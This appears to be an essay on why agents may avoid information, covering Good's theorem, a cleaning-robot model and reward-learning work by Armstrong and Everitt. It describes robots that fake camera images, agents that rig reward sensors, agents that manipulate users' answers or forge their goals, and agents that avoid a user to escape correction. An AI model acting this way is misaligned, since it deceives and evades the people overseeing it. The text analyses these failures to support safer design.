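Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample concerns what counts as an observation. You glance at a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, and can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you think an even number more likely, although the true number is odd. If the true number is even, you will think an odd one more likely. Suppose a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1. Before looking, you would take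 neither. After looking, you would be 67% confident of the wrong answer, so you would buy the losing bet every time. You know this beforehand, so you would do better not to look.

One objection is that you could work out the true position from your evidence, since you receive "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that your eyesight is too imprecise for you to know exactly what evidence you have received. They don't insist that perception works this way, only that the advice to look before you leap should not depend on how it works. A software agent can avoid the problem because its sensor delivers a definite reading. If the agent has an accurate observation kernel and updates on having received that reading, its possible observations are mutually exclusive, as Good assumed.

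The premise that an action is not evidence about the state fails in Newcomb's problem. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A psychologist has already put $1 million in the opaque box if a test predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, which values an action partly as evidence of how the world already is, you should take only the opaque box.

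Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box before you choose. Whatever you saw, taking both boxes would give you $1,000 more, so you would take both. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the prediction is right nine times in ten, you expect $900,000 without the look and $101,000 with it, so you would refuse to look.

Skyrms showed that the theorem does hold in causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. But Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* cites later work in which the theorem fails there too when the probabilities of states depend on the agent's actions. A POMDP planner doesn't normally face this puzzle, since it never treats its next action as evidence about the present state.

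The most theoretical exception involves infinitely many states. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have shown that an agent may pay to avoid information if its probabilities are only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities need not add up to the probability that one of them is true. Such an agent can treat all whole numbers as equally likely, giving each a probability of zero, while being certain that one will come up.

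Suppose it draws two numbers in this way. By symmetry, it may consider each equally likely to be the larger. But once it sees the first number, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the one it saw. It would then pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the second number is larger, although it considers that a bad bet before looking. It knows in advance that this will happen whatever the first number is, so it would rather not see it. The problem can't arise when there are finitely many states, as there are for any agent running on a real computer.

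### Exceptions that a planning agent can meet

The theorem assumes that an agent is certain it will reason well after it looks. Neth argues that hardly anyone should be certain of this. In one example, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. A correct guess wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so she prefers not to bet. Seeing the first toss should make no difference. But Ann thinks she has some probability ε of committing the gambler's fallacy and becoming 90% confident that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take a bet that, by her present judgement, loses 50 cents on average. So a free look at the first toss has an expected value of −ε/2, which is negative however small ε is.

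Neth gives another example, where the look has some use. The coin now has an unknown bias, and seeing heads once should raise Ann's probability of heads next time to 2/3. She can then make a modest bet worth 1/3 of a dollar on average. But she might overreact and make a reckless bet, with an expected value of −2. Looking is worth (1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε, which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. (Neth sets Ann's overconfident estimate at 0.9, where the two bets would look equally good to her, so she has to be slightly more confident than that.)

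Neth suggests that the same worry explains why people sometimes decline medical tests, grade papers without seeing the names, or avoid checking their investments every day, and adds that AI agents can malfunction too. The cleaning robot's worst mistake would be to clean the clean rooms and leave the messy ones. If it expects to do this with probability ε, it expects −1.5 − 5ε from looking. That is worse than cleaning without looking only if ε is more than 0.3, so looking can still be the better choice for a robot that sometimes misuses what it sees.

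An agent may also expect to reason well later but to want different things. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti studied this in 2000, in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*. They considered a person who always gives extra weight to immediate pleasure and can't bind their future self. Suppose that smoking a cigarette tomorrow is worth −1 to you today if the health risk is low and −10 if it is high. Tomorrow you will add 3 for the pleasure, so smoking will seem worth 2 or −7. If you still think the two risks are equally likely, it will seem worth −2.5 on average, and you won't smoke. But if you learn that the risk is low, you will. Judged by what you want today, finding out the risk leaves you worse off by 0.5 on average, so you would rather stay ignorant, even though you expect to interpret the evidence perfectly.

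Both problems arise because the agent has to choose again after it looks. It can avoid them by deciding beforehand what to do after each possible observation. Ahmed and Salow use this idea in their replacement for Good's theorem, which they call Conditionality and which holds that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. The agent doesn't need to learn the answer. For example, it can program a computer to bet on heads if a coin is made of copper and on tails otherwise. Since it can also program the computer to bet on heads in either case, the extra options can't make it worse off.

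A POMDP policy, which assigns an action to every history, is a plan of this kind. An agent that computes its policy in advance and reliably carries it out has no reason to guard against its later choices. An agent that plans afresh at each step, or whose reward function may change during further training, has more reason to do so.

Looking can also change the world. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. An agent that models its actions properly will take into account that checking ruins the match. This exception is common in practice, but the theory doesn't need to change, because the transition rule of a POMDP already includes how looking affects the state.

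The harm is harder to see when it comes from other people's reactions. Wheeler reproduces a game by Martin Osborne in which two players don't know which of two states they are in. While both are ignorant, they settle on moves that give each player 2. If player 2 learns the state, she will be tempted by a move that would give her 3 and player 1 nothing. Player 1 knows this and switches to a safer move, which leaves player 2 with at most 1.5. She would therefore turn down the information even if it were free. If she could look in secret, player 1 would not switch and she would get 3, so the harm comes from player 1 knowing that she has looked. This could matter to any agent that deals with others who can tell what it has observed.

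### When looking changes the reward

For the cleaning robot, the most important premise is that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on whether the agent looks. Good's proof uses the same R(s, a) in both cases. If looking changes those rewards, V(look) and V(now) are computed from different reward tables, and V(look), the average of the maxima in one table, can easily be lower than V(now), the maximum of the averages in the other.

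Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to tell you how a novel ends, or what is planned for your surprise party. You may reasonably refuse, but they do not count this as turning down free evidence, because knowing would spoil the book or the party. Excluding such cases is a sensible way to protect the theorem, but it means that whether information is free depends on what the agent values.

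For an artificial agent, that depends on how its designers write the reward function. If the cleaning robot's penalty depends on the camera image rather than the floor, looking can itself lead to a penalty, so even a robot that reasons perfectly may have reason to keep its camera off.

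## When seeing or believing bad news costs reward

Good's theorem assumes that looking brings no reward or penalty of its own. Suppose that it does, because the designers score what the agent sees or believes and add this score to its other rewards. The value of information then has two parts:

value of information = gain from better decisions + change in reward from the observation or belief itself

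The theorem covers the first term, so that term is never negative. The second term can have either sign. If the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, the agent does better by not looking, and the agent will give up some reward to stay ignorant.

### A penalty for the sight of a mess

Suppose a person inspects the cleaning robot's room at the end and takes away 10 if there is still a mess. The robot can't avoid this inspection. The designers also want the robot to dislike messes, so they subtract k if its camera shows one before it has decided whether to clean. As before, the room has a mess with probability 0.5, and cleaning costs 3. With k = 10, the best plan without looking and the best plan with looking give these rewards:

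| | Room has a mess | Room is clean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera off, clean anyway | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Camera on, clean only if there is a mess | −13 | 0 | −6.5 |

The picture still improves the robot's decision by 1.5 on average, because the robot avoids cleaning a room that is already clean. But half the time, seeing the picture reduces its reward by 10, for an average loss of 5. The value of information is therefore 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, and the robot would give up as much as 3.5 in reward to keep its camera off. If the penalty is k instead of 10, looking gives −1.5 − k/2 and cleaning without looking gives −3, so the robot looks only if k is below 3.

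Despite its ignorance, this robot leaves the floor clean. It cleans every room, including those that don't need it, so the designers' only loss is the wasted effort.

The robot's choice also depends on the probability p that it assigns to a mess. Looking gives −p(3 + k) on average, so with k = 5, looking is the best plan only when p is below 0.375. When a mess is more likely than that, the robot cleans without looking.

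Without the final inspection, the only penalty left is k, and the robot has no reason to clean. It loses nothing if it keeps the camera off and leaves the room alone. If it turns the camera on, it loses k/2 on average and gains nothing from the information, because it would leave any mess there anyway. So it neither looks nor cleans, however small k is.

### How to score a blank

For an observation-based reward, the second term is the average reward for what the agent would see, minus the reward for a blank observation:

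Σₒ Pr(o) R(o) − R(blank)

If seeing a mess gives a reward of −10 and seeing a clean floor gives 0, looking gives an average reward of −5 when p is 0.5. A blank observation with a reward of 0 therefore makes ignorance attractive. If the designers gave a blank a reward of −5, the second term would be zero, and the robot would look exactly when the information was useful. If they set the reward below −5, it would look even when the information was useless.

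But a penalty of 5 for a blank is neutral only when p, the probability of a mess, is 0.5. If p is 0.1, looking lowers the robot's reward by 1 on average, so the robot will give up some reward to look and avoid the penalty. If p is 0.9, looking lowers its reward by 9 on average, so it will accept the penalty to avoid looking. To keep the robot neutral in every room, the designers would have to set the penalty for a blank at 10p, which means computing the score from the robot's belief state.

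### Why the robot may fake a good picture

Leaving the camera off is not the only way to avoid a bad picture. The robot could also hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. Suppose this costs 1, nobody inspects the room, and only the final image counts. The robot can leave its camera off and do nothing, or it can look and deal with any mess by cleaning it up or by faking the picture. Its average total depends on how the designers score the final image:

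| Score for a mess, a clean floor and a blank | Camera off | Look, clean up any mess | Look, fake the picture if there is a mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0, +10, 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| −10, 0, −10 | −10 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

If the designers only penalise the robot for seeing a mess, a blank image scores as well as the best picture. The robot gains nothing by faking a picture, so it stays ignorant. If they instead reward it for seeing a clean floor, a blank image earns nothing, and the photograph is the easiest way to get a picture that does.

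Penalising blanks has the same effect on the robot's preferences as rewarding good sights, because each score in the last row is the score in the middle row minus 10. In both cases the robot looks, but it cleans up a mess only if faking the picture would lower its score by more than 3. The delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent write its own observations, is the extreme case in which faking barely lowers the score.

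### Rewards for beliefs

A belief-based reward can also make an agent avoid information, even if it never rewards or penalises a picture directly. Let v(b) be the reward the agent receives for being in belief state b after it has had the chance to look but before it acts. The second term is then the average of v over the belief states that looking might produce, minus v at the current belief state.

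The sign depends on the shape of v, because an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Averaged over the possible observations, its new probability for any state equals its old one:

Σₒ Pr(o) b(s | o) = Σₒ b(s) Pr(o | s) = b(s)

For example, a camera that is right 80% of the time moves the robot's probability of a mess from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The two results are equally likely, so the average probability after looking is still 0.5.

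By Jensen's inequality, spreading beliefs out in this way never raises the average of a concave function (which curves downwards), never lowers the average of a convex function (which curves upwards), and leaves the average of a linear function unchanged. The three rewards below all give 0 when the robot is certain the room is clean and −10 when it is certain there is a mess. The robot starts at p = 0.5, and its camera is accurate.

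| Reward v(p) | Without looking | Average after looking | Change | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: −10p | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Concave: −10p² | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Convex: −10√p | −7.1 | −5 | +2.1 | 3.6 |

An accurate look leaves the robot certain, so the average reward after looking is the same in every row. The rewards differ only in how they score uncertainty. The concave reward scores an uncertain belief above that average, which gives the robot a reason to stay uncertain. The convex reward scores it below the average, so the robot would give up some reward to look even if it could do nothing about a mess. The value of v at the present belief state thus plays the same role as the score for a blank.

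### People who would rather not know

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain why people refuse free medical tests. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended expected utility theory to include people's feelings about an uncertain future. A patient waiting for a diagnosis may be anxious now, whatever happens later, and the anxiety depends on what the patient believes.

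Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, applied this idea to a patient who can get a free diagnosis and then choose a treatment. The patient's utility is u(E[health | information]), a function of the health she expects given what she knows. If u is concave, bad news hurts her more than equally good news pleases her. She will refuse the diagnosis if the expected loss from this asymmetry is greater than the benefit of better treatment.

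For example, suppose her future health will be 100 if she is well and 36 if she is ill and gets the right treatment. The two are equally likely, and u is the square root. If she learns the diagnosis, her utility will be 10 or 6, which averages 8. If she doesn't, her expected health is 68 minus the average loss from choosing a treatment without the diagnosis. Her utility stays above 8 as long as her expected health is above 64, so she will refuse the diagnosis unless that loss is more than 4.

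In the model, if every possible illness is perfectly treatable, a diagnosis is never bad news, so the patient always wants to know. Anxiety also gives her no reason to neglect precautions that require no information, such as washing her hands or wearing sunscreen.

Kőszegi proved that a patient will almost never avoid small news. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance, so as the possible news gets smaller, the anxiety it causes shrinks faster than the benefit of better treatment. Fear therefore keeps people away from the doctor in serious cases, which are often the ones where a visit would help most. Under stronger assumptions, the patient also goes either to the best doctor available or to none, and never picks a worse one in order to learn less.

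The small-news result depends on the curve being smooth at the patient's present belief. The belief-based penalty mentioned earlier isn't smooth at 0.5, because it jumps from 0 to 10 once the cleaning robot considers a mess more likely than not. If the robot starts at 0.5, a camera that is right only 51% of the time will raise its belief above 0.5 in half of all cases, so even this nearly uninformative picture lowers the robot's reward by 5 on average.

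*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the evidence on people, counts someone as avoiding information only if they know it exists and would not take it even if it were free. In one experiment it describes, participants could learn whether they had either of two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious.

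Some people evidently pay to stay ignorant. But Golman and colleagues point out that concave utility predicts far more avoidance of information than researchers observe. In another experiment, participants paid to find out which of several states they were in, even though the same decision was best in all of them. Curiosity may explain this. A person's reward may therefore be concave in beliefs about some questions and convex in beliefs about others, which makes the theory flexible but hard to test.

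People also seem to have something like an observation-based reward. Investors look at their portfolios less often when the stock market is down, which could be because they dislike believing they have lost money or because they dislike seeing the loss. But when the market is up, they are also more likely to log in several times over a weekend. The market is closed then, so the later logins show nothing new and can't change what investors believe about their wealth. The pleasure must come from something else, perhaps from seeing the number again.

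### Testing for Huntington disease

The best-documented field study of the subject concerns Huntington disease, an incurable inherited brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and a blood test can show with certainty whether they have it. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data on 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they enrolled. Researchers at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada interviewed and examined them roughly every nine months over about ten years.

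Only about 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% did so before they had any symptoms. The laboratory cost was $200 to $300, perhaps twice that with the required consultations, which is little compared with the decisions at stake. People certain they carried the mutation differed from those certain they didn't in five of eight kinds of life choice. For example, they were more than twice as likely to retire. So the information would have been useful to many people, even without a cure.

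The participants who remained untested were too optimistic. Those with few symptoms estimated their risk of carrying the mutation at about 40% on average, when it was about 50%. As symptoms raised the true risk towards 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Among people whose examiners saw unmistakable signs of the disease, 11% said they had no chance of carrying the mutation. Untested people also lived much as if they were healthy. Even those with a risk above 90% made nearly the same choices as people who knew they were free of the mutation, though there was some sign that they retired at a higher rate.

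A patient like Kőszegi's, who interprets all information correctly, would not hold such beliefs. Oster and colleagues therefore use a model in which untested people can choose what to believe but must act on it. Believing that you are healthy makes the future pleasant to think about, but if you are ill, you plan for the wrong future. A test removes the choice, because you can't unlearn the result.

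In the model, being healthy is worth 1. Let p be the true risk, Ω the loss from living as if healthy when you are ill, and δ the weight you give to pleasant anticipation. Up to a certain level of risk, an untested person simply believes that they are healthy, and the value of a free test is

p(Ω − δ) = pΩ − pδ

The first term is the gain from better decisions, and the second is the loss of a comforting belief. Good news changes nothing, because the person already believed it. The person never takes the test if δ is larger than Ω, but if δ is smaller, the test becomes more valuable as the risk rises. With Ω = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the test is worth 0.10 at a risk of 50% and 0.14 at 70%, so a cost of 0.12 would deter only the person at 50% risk.

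This fits the study's other finding that people with more signs of the disease were more likely to take the test. The robot with k = 5 does the opposite, looking only when a mess is unlikely. Kőszegi cites a report of similar behavior in another illness, where women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. The direction of the effect therefore seems to vary between illnesses, and neither model covers all the evidence.

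Another difficulty with the Huntington study is that the disease damages the brain. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, argue that some of the optimism may be a symptom. Patients often fail to notice their own impairments, although they can judge the same abilities accurately in other people. In one study of people who already knew they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first.

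Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the share of people reporting no risk at all was highest among those with the most visible symptoms, whereas the model predicts that this share never rises with the true risk. Their objection is strong for people with advanced symptoms, but it can't explain why people without the mutation also avoided the test. Some of them may have feared that their insurers would learn the result, which is probably why many people who do take the test pay for it themselves.

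### Avoiding disappointment

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, connects the Huntington findings to a reward that an artificial agent could compute for itself. The proposal concerns agents that choose their own goals. Instead of maximising reward, such an agent maximises the total prediction error it expects, where a prediction error is the amount by which things turn out better or worse than it estimated. If V is the true value of pursuing a goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate, the expected total is

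U = V − V̂

An agent that estimates 10 for a goal worth 6 can expect a total of −4, a disappointment, while one that estimates 3 can expect +3, a pleasant surprise. Gershman concludes that agents will avoid information when their estimates are too high and seek it when their estimates are too low, and cites the optimism and low testing rates of people at risk of Huntington disease as an example of the first case.

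The equation only weakly supports this conclusion. Its derivation assumes that V̂ stays fixed while the agent adds up its errors. Subtracting a fixed number doesn't change which policy is best, so for a given goal the agent should still look whenever looking raises V, as Gershman's analysis implies. The estimate can affect which goal the agent chooses, since each goal has its own V̂. But the theory doesn't predict that the agent will avoid information while pursuing one goal without a further assumption, such as a preference for postponing disappointments.

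### The dark room problem

The free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has a more extreme version of the same issue. According to the theory, living things perceive and act to keep surprise low. An observation with probability P has a surprise of −log₂ P bits, so less probable observations are more surprising. Critics objected that an animal following this principle should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing surprising would ever happen.

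To illustrate the objection, suppose the cleaning robot is rewarded only for avoiding surprise. With the camera on, it sees a mess or a clean floor with equal probability, so either image carries 1 bit of surprise. With the camera off, it always receives a blank image, which carries none. Zero surprise is the best possible score, so the robot leaves its camera off.

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) is written as a conversation about this problem between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Chris Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world as well as on its sensations. The sensations in a dark room vary little, but an animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find the room very surprising and leave. Some animals evolved in caves, and they will not find the room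 surprising or leave it.

The reply changes the robot's score for a blank. Suppose the robot's model gives a blank a probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between the two pictures. A blank now carries 6.6 bits of surprise and either picture about 1 bit, so the robot switches its camera on. This answers the objection that surprise minimisers must always prefer the dark.

But as with the penalty for a blank, a robot that seeks predictable images may accept them from any source. Thornton imagines camera robots meant to film a football match while minimising surprise. One robot's model treats areas of plain colour as improbable, so it wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which fits the model better than the match does. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select a better model. Thornton objects that the principle then permits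 almost any behaviour, depending on the model.

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) develop this complaint. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not stay in them, the same kind of explanation could account for anything they do. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either, because it is easy to predict, as in the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction, which they quote, that "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

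In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues reply that an agent that minimises free energy over a long future will explore now, because what it learns will make later observations less surprising. In another reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that people predict good outcomes, such as a full stomach, and hold some of these predictions so firmly that they act to make them true instead of revising them.

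In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer the first reply with the example of a terminally ill person who finally takes an exciting trip, despite having little time left to benefit from better predictions. They answer the second by saying that a prediction counts as optimistic only if it matches what someone wants, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They add that people often work against their own predictions, as when someone who expects to drink too much at a party brings less cash.

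The objection is more serious for a theory of the mind than for a design. A theory that can explain any behaviour by assuming a suitable prediction explains very little, but a designer can choose a model in which blank camera images are improbable, so that the robot keeps its camera on. This behaviour depends on the designer's choice, because minimising surprise under a model in which blank images were probable would lead the robot to keep its camera off.

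## Avoiding evidence about what the goal is

Designers often cannot write a reward function that captures what they want. In many proposals, the agent therefore starts out unsure of its goal and learns it from people's answers, demonstrations or rewards. Such an agent may have reason to avoid evidence about its goal, as well as evidence about the world.

Suppose a user wants either diamonds or rocks, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. It can fetch only one of them. Fetching the right item is worth 10 if the user wants diamonds and 2 if the user wants rocks, and fetching the wrong item is worth 0. The agent can ask the user first, with no penalty.

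If the goal is a fixed fact about what the user wants, an honest answer reveals it. Without asking, the agent's best choice is to fetch diamonds, which yields 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. If it asks, it always fetches the right item, which yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 on average. Asking raises the expected reward by 1, and by Good's theorem it could never lower it, because the unknown goal is one more part of the state.

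Now suppose the designers define the goal as whatever answer the agent hears. The agent still expects 6 if it asks an honest question. But if it can prevent the answer "rocks", perhaps by asking a leading question, the goal is certain to be diamonds and the agent expects 10, which is 4 more than it expects from asking honestly.

| What determines the goal | Don't ask | Ask honestly | Prevent the answer "rocks" |
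|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| The answer the agent hears | 5 | 6 | 10 |

In the top row, preventing the answer "rocks" is no better than not asking, because an answer that is certain to be "diamonds" carries no information.

### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analysed this problem with an example from a comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if that is the right goal. It can ask its programmer first.

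A naive agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values. If the programmer says "cake", it will bake a cake that it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths that it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would hold in that outcome. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

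This remedy doesn't fix a more sophisticated version of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly divided and three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though it knows what the answer would be, because its values change only when it hears the answer. If cakes were the easier option, it would want to ask.

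Armstrong proposed a rule called conservation of expected ethics, which requires that for every action a and every candidate utility function u,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

The agent can still learn, but it can't expect to shift its values in a chosen direction. The same is already true of Bayesian beliefs about the world.

However, the rule is not strict enough. For example, an agent might be able to make either three of one thing or one of another, and learn which is easier before it acts. Without further evidence about which is right, it expects a reward of 1.5. If a reliable source will tell it that the harder option is right, it can expect only 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the probability that each option is right stays at 0.5 on average, as the rule requires. The post *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* gives a starker case, in which a robot predicts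 how people will answer and rewires them to answer the opposite way. This satisfies the rule if the two answers were equally likely before, because they are still equally likely afterward.

Armstrong therefore required the equation to hold conditional on any fact, such as "cake is harder". This condition closes the loophole, but Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies it and suspected it might be too strong to be useful.

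### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions of these ideas. A learning process is a rule P(R | h) that assigns a probability to each reward function R after a complete history h. An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out about a goal that the environment has already settled. Formally, there must be some rule P(R | μ) such that

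P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it expects to learn. If R̄(h) is the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by P(R | h), then

Σₕ P(h | π) · R̄(h)

must be the same for every policy π, and must remain so from any point in the episode onwards. Otherwise the process is riggable.

The running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent says. The child chooses which parent to ask. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1.

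| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent affects | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both the same, either career equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each career equally likely, independently | The answer, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | The answer and its odds | Riggable |

Independent answers make the process influenceable because the parents can disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the goal depends on which parent the child asks, so there is no settled fact about the goal for the child to discover.

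Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the set of allowed environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, so the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

But the substitute goals can be strange. With independent parents, the goal in a world where both would say "banker" becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. An unriggable process can also have very bad results. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change this so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, a white win and a black win are equally likely to be the rewarded outcome,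 so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes allow something worse. Return to the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

| | Banker's reward | Doctor's reward |
|---|---|---|
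| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward. But the child asks the mother, because then the banker's reward applies and the child gets 9, whereas after asking the father the doctor's reward would apply and the child would get 1.

The agent fetching diamonds does the same if preventing the answer "rocks" reduces its reward by 1. Under either goal, it would get 1 more by fetching diamonds without interfering, but it interferes because it expects a reward of 9 if it does and 5 if it doesn't.

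Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. For any riggable process, changing only the possible reward functions can make the best policy do so. A riggable agent may still never behave this way, but only because its actual reward functions don't provide the opportunity.

### Asking what people would have said

One repair is to define the goal by what people would have said if the agent had behaved differently. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope contained an hour ago, the agent can't influence its goal, but if it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never switched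 the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging a message.

In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the goal in each environment is whatever the original process would have learned under that policy. A reader suggested something similar in a comment on *Cake, or death!*, a blog post about the earlier problem. If a possible world includes what the programmer would say if asked, an agent that can predict the answer gains nothing by not asking.

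Armstrong and colleagues tested the fix in a small grid containing a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor, and two parents the agent can ask which it should be. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent keeps a goal split evenly between the two careers. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines its goal. They also scored the standard agent by her answer.

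| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither and heads for the money, which it values at half of 10. When only the mother would say "banker", it makes a pointless trip to hear her answer. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer. These results confirm the theory in an environment designed to fit it, but they don't show how often a practical learning system would be riggable. The true reward in the third row also depends on the experimenters' decision that the mother is right.

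### Reward as evidence

The agent in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function u(s), which depends on the state. A reward of 1 in state s rules out every utility function that gives s any other value.

This change has no effect by itself. After a reward of r in state s, every utility function the agent still considers possible has u(s) = r. The agent therefore expects a utility of r, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising reward.

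For example, suppose a chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1. If it loses and rigs its sensor to report 1, it will take the rigged reading as proof that losing was the goal. The agent foresees this and expects a utility of 1, so it loses on purpose.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent's sensor will report r in state s, and C(r | s) the probability the agent currently assigns to s having true utility r. The agent may take an action only if B and C are equal for every reward and every state that might result. With the rigged sensor, B(1 | lost) is 1 but C(1 | lost) is 1/3, so the action is forbidden. With an unrigged sensor, losing is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

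Under the restriction, the agent's expected belief about utility after the reward equals its belief before:

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

This is a version of conservation of expected ethics, and it still allows learning. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They proved that the value of a permitted action depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's prior beliefs about utility, so the agent gains nothing by tampering.

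The test is useful because designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering, but it can miss some of them. If the two utility functions in the chess example were equally likely, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would pass the test, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The agent would have no incentive to install such a sensor, but the restriction wouldn't stop it from doing so by accident.

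In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires B and C to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and how to guarantee this in a realistic agent is an open question.

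### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that can change the reward function in use, or keep the user from correcting it. (They treat tampering with the function's input separately.) In their grid world, the user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent comes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each item between −1 and +1. They worked out what five kinds of agent would do:

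| How the agent evaluates its plans | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward function will be in force | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything |
| By its present reward function, expecting later choices to follow any new one | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if later choices would follow it too | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds |
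| By the user's intended reward function, which it tries to learn | Visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
| By the reward function the user would have set under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

Like the naive agent in the cake example, the agent that avoids the user protects its present goal from a later self with a different one. An agent that plans as if its goal would never change has no such motive. Armstrong had sought a similar indifference by adding compensating terms to the utility function, so that the agent neither gains nor loses when its goal changes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) extended such methods to POMDPs in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. But an indifferent agent has no reason to prepare for a correction or to protect the means of correcting it.

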